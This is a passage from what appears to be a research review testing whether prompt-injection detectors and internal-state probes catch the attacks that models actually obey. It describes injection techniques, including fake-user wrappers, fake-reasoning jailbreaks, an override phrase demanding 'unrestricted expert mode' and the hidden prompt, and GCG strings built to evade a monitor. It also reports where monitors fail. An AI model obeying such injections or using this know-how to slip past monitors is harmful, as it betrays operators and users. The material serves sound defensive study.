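Biswas chose three detectors that anyone can download: ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each scores how likely a text is to be an attack, from 0 to 1. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection and kept it for all later tests.

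The injections came from BIPIA, a Microsoft collection. Biswas added one instruction to the end of each e-mail or table. Of the 210 attacks, 60 were meant to insert a scam or misinformation into the answer. The other 150 were meant to change its form, for instance by making the model translate it, encode it or replace words with emoji.

Two small models with no defence against injections, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, then summarised each document. A program checked the summaries for signs of obedience that it could recognise reliably, such as emoji or a scam link, and a judge model assessed the other cases. The models' summaries of documents without injections almost never showed these signs.

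About 41% of the injections worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. The table compares the attacks each detector missed with those it caught.

| Detector | Model | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that worked | Share of working attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 43% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 37% | 60% |
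| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Qwen2.5-3B | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 27% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 18% | 98% |

The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, too few to compare with the ones it missed. For the two larger detectors, missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones.

A detector that caught successful attacks at a higher rate than failed ones would miss mostly harmless attacks. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A detector that caught 90% of the successful attacks and 50% of the failed ones would catch 580 attacks, of which 31% succeeded, and miss 420, of which 5% succeeded. If it instead caught 50% of the successful attacks and 90% of the failed ones, 12% of the caught attacks and 56% of the missed ones would have succeeded.

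Equal success rates mean that a detector's verdict carries no information about whether an attack works. By Bayes' theorem,

P(missed | worked) = P(missed) × P(worked | missed) / P(worked).

If missed attacks work as often as attacks in general, the last two terms cancel, and the detector misses the same share of working attacks as of all attacks. The figures come close to this. ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of all attacks and 64% to 68% of working ones, while the larger Prompt Guard missed 56% of all attacks and 53% to 60% of working ones.

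Blocking every document that ProtectAI-v2 flagged would have reduced the attack success rate on the larger model from 41% to 26%. Blocking the same number of attacks at random would have reduced it to 28%.

With only 210 attacks, the study could have overlooked a moderate difference in success rate between caught and missed attacks. For ProtectAI-v2 on the larger model, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 6 percentage points lower for caught attacks to 22 points higher. Biswas therefore found no evidence that the detectors catch working attacks more often than failed ones, but didn't rule it out.

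ProtectAI-v2 is also a poor test of the question because it hardly recognised these injections. It flagged 40% of the harmless e-mails and tables but only 32% of those with an injection. The 1% false-positive rate held only on the collection Biswas used to set the threshold. When Biswas reset the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless e-mails and tables, ProtectAI-v2 missed at least 98% of the attacks.

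The larger Prompt Guard provides better evidence because it could partly distinguish documents with injections from harmless ones, flagging 44% of the former and 14.5% of the latter. It still flagged successful and failed attacks at similar rates.

Many of the successful attacks were mild. The instruction to use emoji worked every time on both models and accounts for about a third of the successes. An operator might care much less about emoji in an answer than about a scam link. The success rates measure how often the model obeyed and don't account for how much damage obeying would do.

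### Harmful wording and ordinary documents

Biswas tested what the detectors react to by comparing instructions with harmful and harmless wording, each presented alone and inside a document. An instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed inside a document, so a detector that recognises such injections should score it higher there than alone. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
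|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The larger Prompt Guard reacted mainly to harmful wording. In the main test, it caught 78% of the attacks that inserted scams or misinformation, but only 31% of those that changed the form of the answer. This helps explain why it didn't single out the attacks that worked, since a model can obey a harmless-sounding instruction to translate its answer as readily as a harmful one.

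ProtectAI-v2 doesn't fit well with Biswas's conclusion that all three detectors react to harmful content. When the instructions stood alone, it scored the harmless wording higher than the harmful wording. Its score for the harmless-sounding instruction fell sharply when that instruction was inside a document.

Length did not cause the fall. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary text or meaningless padding. ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 with the ordinary text and 0.600 with the padding, so coherent surrounding text seems to make the detector miss the injection.

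The attacks the detectors missed also scored very low, averaging between 0.001 and 0.007 depending on the detector and attack type. An operator could not find them by sending borderline cases to a human reviewer, because the detectors scored them like ordinary safe documents.

Harmless-sounding injections can sometimes be recognised from their text. Biswas also asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of a "yes" as a score. On the attacks that changed the answer's form, this score had an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.42 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.63 for the larger Prompt Guard, but it missed 80% of those attacks at a threshold set on the standard collection. Even a detector that finds every injection may still be unable to show which ones the model obeyed. Gupta and Tembey's study is a better test of this because some of its methods recognise injections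 well.

### Five ways to read a model's internal state

Gupta and Tembey adapted five methods to Qwen3.6 and to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. The methods measure different things, but none was trained on examples labelled by whether an attack had worked.

**PIShield** looks for signs that a text contains an instruction. A document that a model has to summarise usually contains no instructions for the model, so an injected one should leave a trace in the hidden state. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, built the detector in three steps:

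1. Collect the hidden state at the last token of clean and injected texts, for every layer of the model.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer to separate the two kinds of text.
3. Keep the layer whose probe is most accurate on examples it hasn't seen.

In Zou and colleagues' own tests, PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones. Both figures measure how well PIShield detected injections in the text, not whether a model obeyed them.

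**J-Lens**, short for Jacobian lens, translates a hidden state into words that the model is ready to say, even if it never says them. Anthropic researchers built it as a general tool for studying models, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses the Jacobian again, this time to relate each layer to the model's final one. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average the Jacobian over 1,000 ordinary prompts, and over the current token and those that follow:

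J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying a hidden state h by J_ℓ estimates its typical effect on the model's final layer. The model's usual output step then turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax( W × norm(J_ℓ h) ),

where W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns them into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model is generally disposed to say from what it happens to be saying in one context.

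In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a Claude model read suspicious search results, and J-Lens showed that the model had internally identified them as a prompt injection. Gupta and Tembey built a detector by training a small classifier on how highly J-Lens ranked words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Their detector also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so it cannot block an answer before the model begins to write.

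**Attention Tracker** (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measures where the model draws its information from. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much the token contributes to the head's output. The paper found that during an attack, some heads shift weight from the user's instruction to the injected one.

To find these heads, they used 30 ordinary sentences and the same sentences with an added command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if its attention to the user's instruction fell by a wide margin:

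μ_normal − μ_attack > 4 × (σ_normal + σ_attack),

where μ is the average attention and σ its standard deviation. Gupta and Tembey's version kept 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. For each head, it calculates

focus = A_task / (A_task + A_content),

where A_task is the attention to the user's task and A_content the attention to the outside material. The attack score is 1 minus the average focus. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the task and 0.2 to the outside material, its focus is 0.75 and it contributes 0.25 to the average. If an injection reverses the two amounts, it contributes 0.75.

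The other two methods are probes. Chat models mark each piece of text with a role, such as system, user or tool. **Role probes** estimate which role the model has internally assigned to a passage. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained role probes on identical text marked with different roles, so that the probes could not rely on the text's content. Gupta and Tembey used a role probe to measure how much the outside material resembled system text, which carries the operator's authority.

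The **exposure probe**, like the standard probe tested on AgentDojo, checks whether the latest tool output contains an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on the hidden state just before the model starts to answer.

### Results for attacks that worked and attacks that failed

Each model received 2,000 attacks in prompts with one field for the user's task and another for the outside material. GPT-5.6-luna judged every response twice under different instructions, and a further assessment settled disagreements and doubtful cases. Qwen obeyed 800 of the injections and Gemma obeyed 569.

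Gupta and Tembey then compared the attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. They calculated one AUROC for the attacks that worked and another for those that failed.

| Method | Qwen, worked | Qwen, failed | Gemma, worked | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
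| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens were better at separating failed attacks from harmless prompts. Attention Tracker, the role probe and the exposure probe were better at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts. On Gemma, J-Lens performed close to chance on successful attacks, even though it had access to the beginning of the response.

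The same contrast appears in the average scores on Qwen when harmless prompts are left out. Attention Tracker gave working attacks an average score of 0.808 and failed ones 0.475, while PIShield gave working attacks 0.594 and failed ones 0.856. A high PIShield score on Qwen was therefore more typical of an attack that the model ignored than of one that worked.

An evaluation that combined all the attacks would have hidden this difference. On Qwen, the overall AUROC was 0.793 for PIShield and 0.794 for Attention Tracker. The overall figure is an average of the two results, weighted by how many attacks worked. For PIShield, it is

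0.4 × 0.637 + 0.6 × 0.898 ≈ 0.79.

If 10% of the attacks had worked and the two separate results had stayed the same, PIShield's overall AUROC would have been 0.87 and Attention Tracker's 0.72. If 90% had worked, PIShield's would have been 0.66 and Attention Tracker's 0.92. Someone choosing between them by overall AUROC could therefore pick either one, depending on what share of the test attacks worked.

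A method can be better at detecting failed attacks than working ones and still detect many working ones. On Gemma, PIShield's AUROC of 0.821 for working attacks was slightly above the role probe's 0.802. Attention Tracker also scored above 0.5 on failed attacks, so an alarm from it doesn't show that the model obeyed. Gupta and Tembey did not set thresholds, so their results don't show how many working attacks each method would catch at a false-positive rate an operator could tolerate.

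### Recognising an attack and being influenced by it

Gupta and Tembey explain the split by distinguishing recognition from influence. Some methods measure recognition, detecting that the model has registered a suspicious or conflicting instruction, while others measure influence, detecting that the instruction is shaping the response. Recognition can be strongest when an attack is too obvious to work.

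Two of their examples fit this explanation. In one, meeting notes ended with an order to ignore all rules, enter "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal the hidden prompt. Qwen declined and summarised the meeting. In the other, a record of a failed login contained an instruction to act as a security consultant and extract as much exploitable detail as possible. The instruction was close to the analysis the user had asked for, and Gemma explained what an attacker could learn from the record.

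The original Attention Tracker paper also offers some support. Hung and colleagues found that, among several types of injection, those with higher success rates drew more attention away from the user's instruction. Gupta and Tembey also point to BASIS, a detector with separate probes for whether an injection is present and whether the model obeys it.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction by changing a model's internal state. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service assistant and used injections to make it abandon that role. A probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at each of the model's 36 layers.

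They then took cases in which the model had obeyed the injection and, one layer at a time, replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the average state from cases in which the model had resisted. Through layer 18, this rarely changed the outcome. At layer 24, it made the model resist in about 90% of cases, and random changes of the same size had much less effect. Information about the attack was therefore available in layers where this replacement rarely changed whether the model obeyed.

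The experiment does not show that the early layers are unimportant. Wen and colleagues changed only the last token's state, so information about the attack could still reach later layers from the earlier tokens.

The results were also weaker for injections in retrieved documents, the kind Gupta and Tembey studied. In a test with 600 such injections, the replacement made the model resist 43% of the time, no more often than a random change. In a separate test of only 44 cases, a replacement taken from direct attacks worked 95.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues also found a weaker effect in agents, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their smaller networks. Both of Gupta and Tembey's models are mixture-of-experts models.

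The exposure probe did better than PIShield on attacks that worked and worse on attacks that failed. This difference is hard to explain with a simple division between recognizing an injection and being influenced by it. Both methods are trained on labels that record whether an injection is present, and both read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The exposure probe even reads an earlier layer than PIShield on both models.

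The difference may come from the training examples. Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on simulated agents from AgentDojo and PIShield on pairs of clean and injected prompts. If AgentDojo's injections resemble the ones that worked on Qwen and Gemma, the exposure probe could favour those attacks without measuring influence.

### Other explanations for the difference

Length could account for part of Attention Tracker's result. Its score depends on how attention divides between the task and the outside material, and long material may draw more attention because it contains more tokens. In Zou and colleagues' tests on two collections of long documents, the original version of Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 99% of the clean documents. If successful attacks were in longer documents than failed ones, Attention Tracker could give them higher scores because of length alone. Gupta and Tembey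 acknowledge that differences in length, wording, source or type of attack may have contributed to their results.

Attention Tracker also does badly on some agent tasks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) measured how well Attention Tracker detected the presence of an injection, using five models. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, which have long, structured tool outputs. In one model, attention to the user's task rose in about 42% of the attention heads during these attacks. Attention Tracker ignores such heads because it keeps only those whose attention to the task falls.

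Kawasaki and Lee built a version of Attention Tracker that gives each attention head its own weight. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. The AgentDojo set had just 51 examples, and they did not separate attacks that worked from attacks that failed. The drop is still a reason to doubt that Attention Tracker's score of 0.949 on Qwen would carry over to an agent that reads long web pages.

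Gupta and Tembey also took attacks that had failed, added a line telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request, and kept the variants that then worked. These adapted attacks make up 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. A detector might react to the added line rather than to the model's obedience.

The adapted attacks cannot explain why Attention Tracker detects working attacks better than failed ones. The AUROC for a group of attacks is the average for its members, so even if every adapted attack had scored above every harmless prompt, the other working attacks would have an AUROC of at least 0.945 on Qwen and about 0.81 on Gemma. Both figures are well above those for failed attacks.

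The adapted attacks could explain some of the other differences on Gemma, including the role probe's small advantage on working attacks. PIShield's AUROC of 0.821 on working attacks could also be a weighted average of 0.98 on the ordinary ones, the same as on failed attacks, and about 0.59 on the adapted ones. On Qwen, there are too few adapted attacks to explain PIShield's result. Even if all 53 had scored below every harmless prompt, PIShield's AUROC on the other working attacks would be at most 0.68, compared with 0.898 on failed attacks.

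The results also apply only to the versions that Gupta and Tembey built. PIShield normally reads only the outside material, but their version read the whole prompt, including the user's task, which is itself an instruction. They tested the exposure probe on a prompt format that was not in its training data. The two models are similar in size, and every prompt clearly separated the task from the outside material, which an agent's real context may not do.

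A stronger test would compare pairs of injections with the same length, source and request, where the model obeyed one and ignored the other. If Attention Tracker still scored the obeyed injections higher, differences between types of attack could no longer explain the result.

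## Can a monitor tell before the answer whether an attack will succeed?

Gupta and Tembey did not train any of their five methods on examples labelled by outcome, so a monitor that learned from such labels might predict success better. Two studies have tried this. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicted which prompt injections a model would obey with an AUROC of 0.953. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covered many more kinds of attack and got 0.512, barely better than guessing.

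The two results conflict less than they seem to. Qin and colleagues tested their monitor on the same types of injection it was trained on. Guo and colleagues looked for a general sign of success across 40 attacks, using much cruder information about the model's internal state. A monitor can probably predict whether familiar attacks will succeed on a model it was trained for, but neither study shows that it can do so for unfamiliar attacks.

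### A probe trained on obedience

Most injection defences refuse to answer whenever they find an injection. If the model would have ignored the injection anyway, the refusal only stops the user from getting the task done. Qin and colleagues built BASIS to avoid these needless refusals.

BASIS uses almost the same measure as Attention Tracker. For each attention head, it calculates

ρ = S_instruction / (S_instruction + S_data + ε),

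where the two S terms are the total attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the operator's instruction and to the outside material, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Attention Tracker averages a few heads chosen in advance, while BASIS computes the ratio for every head and learns a weight for each.

BASIS has two linear probes. The presence probe learns to separate clean prompts from attacked ones. The obedience probe trains only on attacked prompts, with labels for whether the model obeyed. To get these labels, Qin and colleagues let the model answer each attacked prompt once and checked whether it had followed the injection. The finished monitor works in four steps:

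1. Record the attention ratios while the model reads the prompt.
2. Calculate the presence score. If it is below its threshold, let the model answer.
3. Otherwise, calculate the obedience score. If that is below its threshold, let the model answer despite the injection.
4. Refuse only if both scores are above their thresholds.

The model has to read the prompt anyway, so BASIS needs no extra run.

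Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on six open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models classified the sentiment of a text, translated, summarised, or answered questions about a passage. Each injection was an instruction to output only an exact string, such as "banana smoothie recipe".

The presence score detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 on every model. But among the attacked prompts, it predicted whether the model would obey the injection with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the obedience probe.

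Most of the improvement came from the outcome labels and very little from having two steps. A single probe trained to predict obedience on clean and attacked prompts together had an AUROC of 0.949. The two probes in BASIS relied on largely different attention heads. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads for each task and the obedience probe used 100 to 300.

### Fewer needless refusals

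The table shows results for sentiment classification with Qwen3-8B. Qin and colleagues wrote six versions of the operator's prompt, each with one more protection than the one before, and tested 500 attacks on each version. The third column is calculated from their published rates.

| Protection added | Attacks obeyed | Obeyed attacks refused | Ignored attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 96% | 12.4% |
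| Instruction moved to the system prompt | 265 | 93% | 8.9% |
| Tags around the outside material | 43 | 79% | 9.2% |
| Cue for the answer at the end | 50 | 88% | 6.2% |
| Reminder of the task after the material | 0 | – | 0.2% |
| Warning to ignore embedded instructions | 0 | – | 0.0% |

Using the presence probe alone would have meant refusing every attack in the table, including those that failed on Qwen. With either of the last two prompts, this would have caused 500 refusals and prevented no compromised outputs. Rewriting the prompt improved security more here than any monitor could, although moving the instruction to the system prompt made more attacks succeed.

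Averaged over all models and tasks, BASIS refused 93.2% of the attacks that the model would have obeyed and 18.4% of those the model would have ignored. It was less accurate on some tasks. On translation with Qwen3-32B and the most protective prompt, it refused about 74% of the attacks the model would have obeyed and 38% of those the model would have ignored.

An attacker who can see the probe's scores can also learn to evade it. Qin and colleagues used GCG, which searches for an effective string of tokens, to create 50 attacks designed to both work and get a low obedience score. Of these, 45 worked. BASIS refused 73% of those 45 and missed the other 12, whereas it refused 94% of the ordinary attacks that worked in the same setting.

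Averaging the obedience scores over many attacks lets an operator compare prompts before using them. Qin and colleagues did this for 144 combinations of model, task and prompt, and higher predicted resistance closely tracked lower attack success (rank correlation −0.99). But the probe was trained on attacks against the same prompts, so this doesn't show that it could rate a new one.

### Injections that the model treats as the user's words

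Ye and colleagues predicted whether attacks would succeed without training on outcomes. Their role probes, which Gupta and Tembey later adapted, estimate whether the model internally treats a passage as coming from the user, a tool or some other source. If a model follows instructions from users but not from web pages, an injection should work better when the model treats it as the user's words.

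To test this, they asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They kept the command the same but wrapped it in 212 different ways. Some wrappers were statements that the text came from the user, and others imitated the chat formatting of another model. The probe measured how closely the model's internal representation of the command, excluding the wrapper, resembled that of user text.

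Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Wrappers that claimed to be from the user made up 24% of all wrappers but 100% of those with the top 5% of scores. The score also predicted success among these wrappers alone, so it measured more than the presence of that claim.

Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with a jailbreak in which the attacker adds a fake train of thought concluding that the request is allowed. The model may treat this as its own private reasoning. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time).

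The style mattered much more. When another language model rewrote the fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The role probe's average probability that the text was the model's own reasoning fell from 79% to 29%.

These experiments are good evidence that the source a model attributes to a text affects whether the model obeys it, but weaker evidence that a monitor could predict whether a particular attack will succeed. Ye and colleagues varied the wrapper or the style to change the role scores while keeping the request the same, whereas real attacks also differ in what they ask for and in the task they interrupt. Even in the highest-scoring group, 30% of the injections failed.

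### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

Dong and colleagues trained their exposure probes on eight combinations of attack, application and system prompt from the agent simulation AgentDojo. In the hardest test, where the attack, application and system prompt were all new, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, the largest of which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly and kept the versions that compromised the agent. Without retraining, the exposure probes detected these versions with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. A high exposure score therefore doesn't mean that the model will resist the attack.

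A second test suggests that the probes mostly detect features of the text. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the records of other models' conversations and applied Qwen's probe, which did about as well as the probes built for those models. Qwen's internal state can't directly show what another model is about to do, so an exposure score that transfers this well probably isn't measuring much of the attacked model's reaction.

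The researchers call the mismatch between recognising an injection and resisting it a "knowledge–action gap". They read the agents' written reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had detected an injection. In some failures, the agent never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In others, it recognised the risk but did not let it affect its next action.

When the reasoning did contain an effective defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time. Agents usually write this reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads it could prevent the action. But an operator would also need to know how often attacks failed without such reasoning. If that were 90%, the reasoning would add little information.

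Dong and colleagues also tried to find out what their probes were detecting. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a question with two possible answers, such as whether an injection risk was present, and read the probability of each answer. They tried 128 statements to find those that best matched the probe's scores.

For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, the best match was a statement that injected instructions might influence the model's response or make it abandon the user's task. These three models nevertheless followed injected instructions least often, with an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that models resist better when they connect the risk to what they are planning to do. Eight models are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason not to predict that an attack will succeed just because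 the model appears to recognize the risk of being hijacked.

An exposure score can still be useful if the response to it is mild. When the score passed a threshold, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning. On a set of difficult attacks, the share that Qwen3-8B followed fell from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the share that Qwen3.5-27B followed fell from 34.6% to zero. Inserting the warning on every turn was about as effective against attacks but interfered more with normal tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 54% of those tasks with the constant warning, compared with 69% when the score triggered it.

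### Shortcuts in the exposure results

High exposure scores may partly reflect how researchers build their tests. Kale and Vishwanath's formula, which uses only position and length, scored about as high in familiar applications as Dong and colleagues' probes did in unfamiliar ones, which are a harder test.

Li and colleagues warned, from a study of 80 agent runs, that probes can learn quirks of a dataset instead of the meaning of an injection. Dong and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found the same problem with small training sets, where the probe did much better on its training data than on new combinations. The difference shrank as they added examples. They also tested the Qwen3-8B probe on two other simulations and got an AUROC of 0.965.

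This makes it unlikely that the probes had simply memorised particular attacks, but they could still rely on a shortcut that the training and test data share. If injections make tool outputs longer in every simulation, for example, a probe that detects length will pass every test. Kale and Vishwanath checked for this more directly by comparing each attack with a harmless text of similar length at the same point in the conversation.

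A probe trained to predict success can use a different shortcut, learning which attacks, models or prompts have high success rates and so appearing to predict the outcome of individual attempts.

### Forty attacks with no common sign of success

Guo and colleagues collected 40 published attack methods, including jailbreak suffixes, manipulative conversations, prompt injections and poisoned documents. The collection also included backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training or weights. They ran every attack on five open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and matched 100,000 attacked prompts with clean prompts for the same tasks.

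Their exposure detector reads every layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It flags a prompt that resembles known attacks or has a large Mahalanobis distance from normal prompts. When they left one attack method out of the training data and tested the detector on it, AUROC averaged 0.993. The detector caught 81.1% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.70%.

Much of that signal was also in the wording. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of words and characters had an AUROC of 0.989 and caught 92.7% of the attacks, though it missed every attack from at least one method.

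Guo and colleagues then tried to predict which attacks would succeed, using 40,640 attempts with known outcomes. They calculated an AUROC for each of 194 combinations of attack and model. The average was 0.512 on models that the predictor had trained on and 0.518 when both the model and the attack were new. An operator would have had to flag about 90% of the failed attacks to catch 95% of the successful ones.

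Their explanation is that a model is exposed to an attack while it reads the prompt, but the outcome is decided later. This can't be true of every attack, because BASIS also finished its measurements before the model wrote anything and still identified most of the injections that would work.

When Guo and colleagues pooled all the attempts and calculated a single AUROC, it rose from 0.512 to 0.656. It rose because the predictor could recognise combinations of attack and model with high success rates. The predictor was no better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones with the same attack on the same model.

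### How pooling creates a signal

Suppose attack A works in 70 of 100 attempts and attack B works in 20 of 100. A monitor can identify only which attack is being used, so it scores every A attempt 0.7 and every B attempt 0.2. Among attempts with the same attack, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The pooled AUROC compares each of the 90 successes with each of the 110 failures, which makes 9,900 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the success has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied.

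| Success | Failure | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 70 × 80 = 5,600 | 5,600 |
| A | A | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 |
| B | A | 20 × 30 = 600 | 0 |
| Total | | 9,900 | 7,450 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,450 / 9,900, or about 0.75, even though the monitor can't distinguish between successful and failed attempts that use the same attack.

This effect could be large in the data from Guo and colleagues, because success rates varied widely between models. Overall rates ranged from 18% on GPT-OSS-20B to 49% on DeepSeek-R1-7B, and one backdoor attack worked 87% of the time on Qwen3-4B but 3% of the time on Gemma-3-12B. Even prompt length had a pooled AUROC of 0.593, but its AUROC averaged only 0.507 when calculated separately for each combination.

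The pooled figure can be misleading, depending on what the operator wants to know. Someone who runs a single model learns nothing useful from a score that is higher for more vulnerable models. But if attack A works much more often than attack B on that model, a monitor that can tell them apart helps a reviewer decide what to check first. The 0.512 figure leaves out this information, and the 0.656 figure mixes it with differences between models that the operator can't use.

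### Does pooling explain the success of BASIS?

Qin and colleagues appear to have pooled attacks against all six versions of the operator's prompt when they calculated their AUROCs for obedience. Qwen3-8B obeyed 265 of 500 attacks with one version and none with two others, so pooling could raise the AUROCs a lot. Based on the counts in the table, a score that identified only the prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.85 on sentiment classification. That score would be useless in practice because operators already know which prompt they are using.

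BASIS did better, with an AUROC of 0.986 on the same task and model. It also distinguished obeyed from ignored attacks when the prompt stayed the same. With the unprotected prompt, it refused 95.5% of obeyed attacks and 12.4% of ignored ones. If each obeyed attack is paired with each ignored one, then in about 84% of pairs (0.955 × 0.876) the obeyed attack scored above the threshold and the ignored one did not. The AUROC for that prompt alone must therefore be at least about 0.84.

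On translation with Qwen3-32B, BASIS had less of an advantage. Identifying the prompt would give an AUROC of about 0.77, and BASIS scored 0.851.

The obedience probe could also be using the type of attack as a shortcut. Qin and colleagues used six types of injection, ranging from a plain request for different output to a fake administrator notice. All six appeared in both the training and test data. If fake notices usually worked and plain requests usually failed, the probe could score well by recognising the type.

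Qin and colleagues showed that the presence probe could detect types of injection it had not trained on, but did not report the same test for the obedience probe. Recognising the type of injection does not raise a probe's score in Guo and colleagues' averages, so if the obedience probe relies on type, that could explain much of the disagreement. Training BASIS on five types and testing it on the sixth, with a separate AUROC for each prompt, would show how much.

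### Other differences between the studies

The studies also differ in what they measured and what they asked the monitor to predict.

| Study | What the monitor reads | Labels used in training | New in the test | Attempts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | How each attention head divides its attention | Whether the model obeyed | Individual prompts | Six types of injection, six operator prompts |
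| Ye and colleagues | The role the model assigns to the injected command | Role marks on ordinary text | All the attacks | One command in 212 wrappers |
| Guo and colleagues | Summaries of how far the hidden state moved | Whether the attack succeeded | Tasks, or both model and attack | Same attack on the same model |

Guo and colleagues may well have found so little because their measurements were crude. To predict success, they compared each attacked prompt with its clean counterpart and summarised how far the hidden state had moved in each layer. The summaries included the average distance and the layer where it was largest, but not the direction. Two attacks could therefore produce the same summaries even if one moved the hidden state towards refusal and the other towards compliance.

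Guo and colleagues' exposure detector kept more information, including a compressed version of the hidden state. The gap between 0.993 for exposure and 0.512 for success therefore reflects different measurements as well as a difference in difficulty. They acknowledge that a more detailed record might recover what the summaries lost. BASIS kept a separate number for every attention head, and its obedience probe typically used more than a hundred of them.

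A single rule may also fail to predict success across many attacks. Guo and colleagues found that the differences between successful and failed attacks were small and sometimes pointed in opposite directions on different models. If a large shift meant success for one attack and failure for another, a shared rule could score close to 0.5 even if a separate rule for each attack worked well. Qin and colleagues trained separate probes for each model and task, and all their attacks had the same goal of replacing the model's answer with a fixed string.

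That goal also makes the outcome easier to predict. The model has to start writing either the attacker's string or the requested answer, so its first word often determines whether the attack succeeds. But in many jailbreaks the outcome depends on the whole response, because a model can begin helpfully and then leave out the dangerous details, or provide them after an opening warning.

Judging these responses is harder too. Guo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 for many of them and say that their automatic labels should not be treated as validated truth. Wrong labels would lower the measured AUROC, but probably can't explain a result so close to 0.5. If half the attacks really succeeded and the judge mislabelled 20% of both successes and failures, a perfect predictor would still score

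0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80.

The same arithmetic limits any monitor's predictions on a live chatbot, where one prompt can produce different answers. Suppose half of all attack prompts work 80% of the time and the other half work 20% of the time. A monitor that knew these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of 0.80, because the outcome of each attempt would still be partly random. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by making the models choose their words without randomness. If operators don't do the same, predictions made before the answer will probably be less accurate than a reliable check of the answer itself.

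## How many harmful answers come without a sign of attack?

An operator can also check what share of harmful answers came from prompts that a monitor would have flagged. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests. When the requests were worded indirectly, the model answered more than half of them, and seven monitors missed between 45% and 96% of those it answered.

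Karne chose and rewrote the requests, so these figures don't measure what share of harmful answers goes unflagged in real traffic. But they show that a monitor can score well on standard tests and still miss most of the requests that lead to harmful answers.

### One request in three wordings

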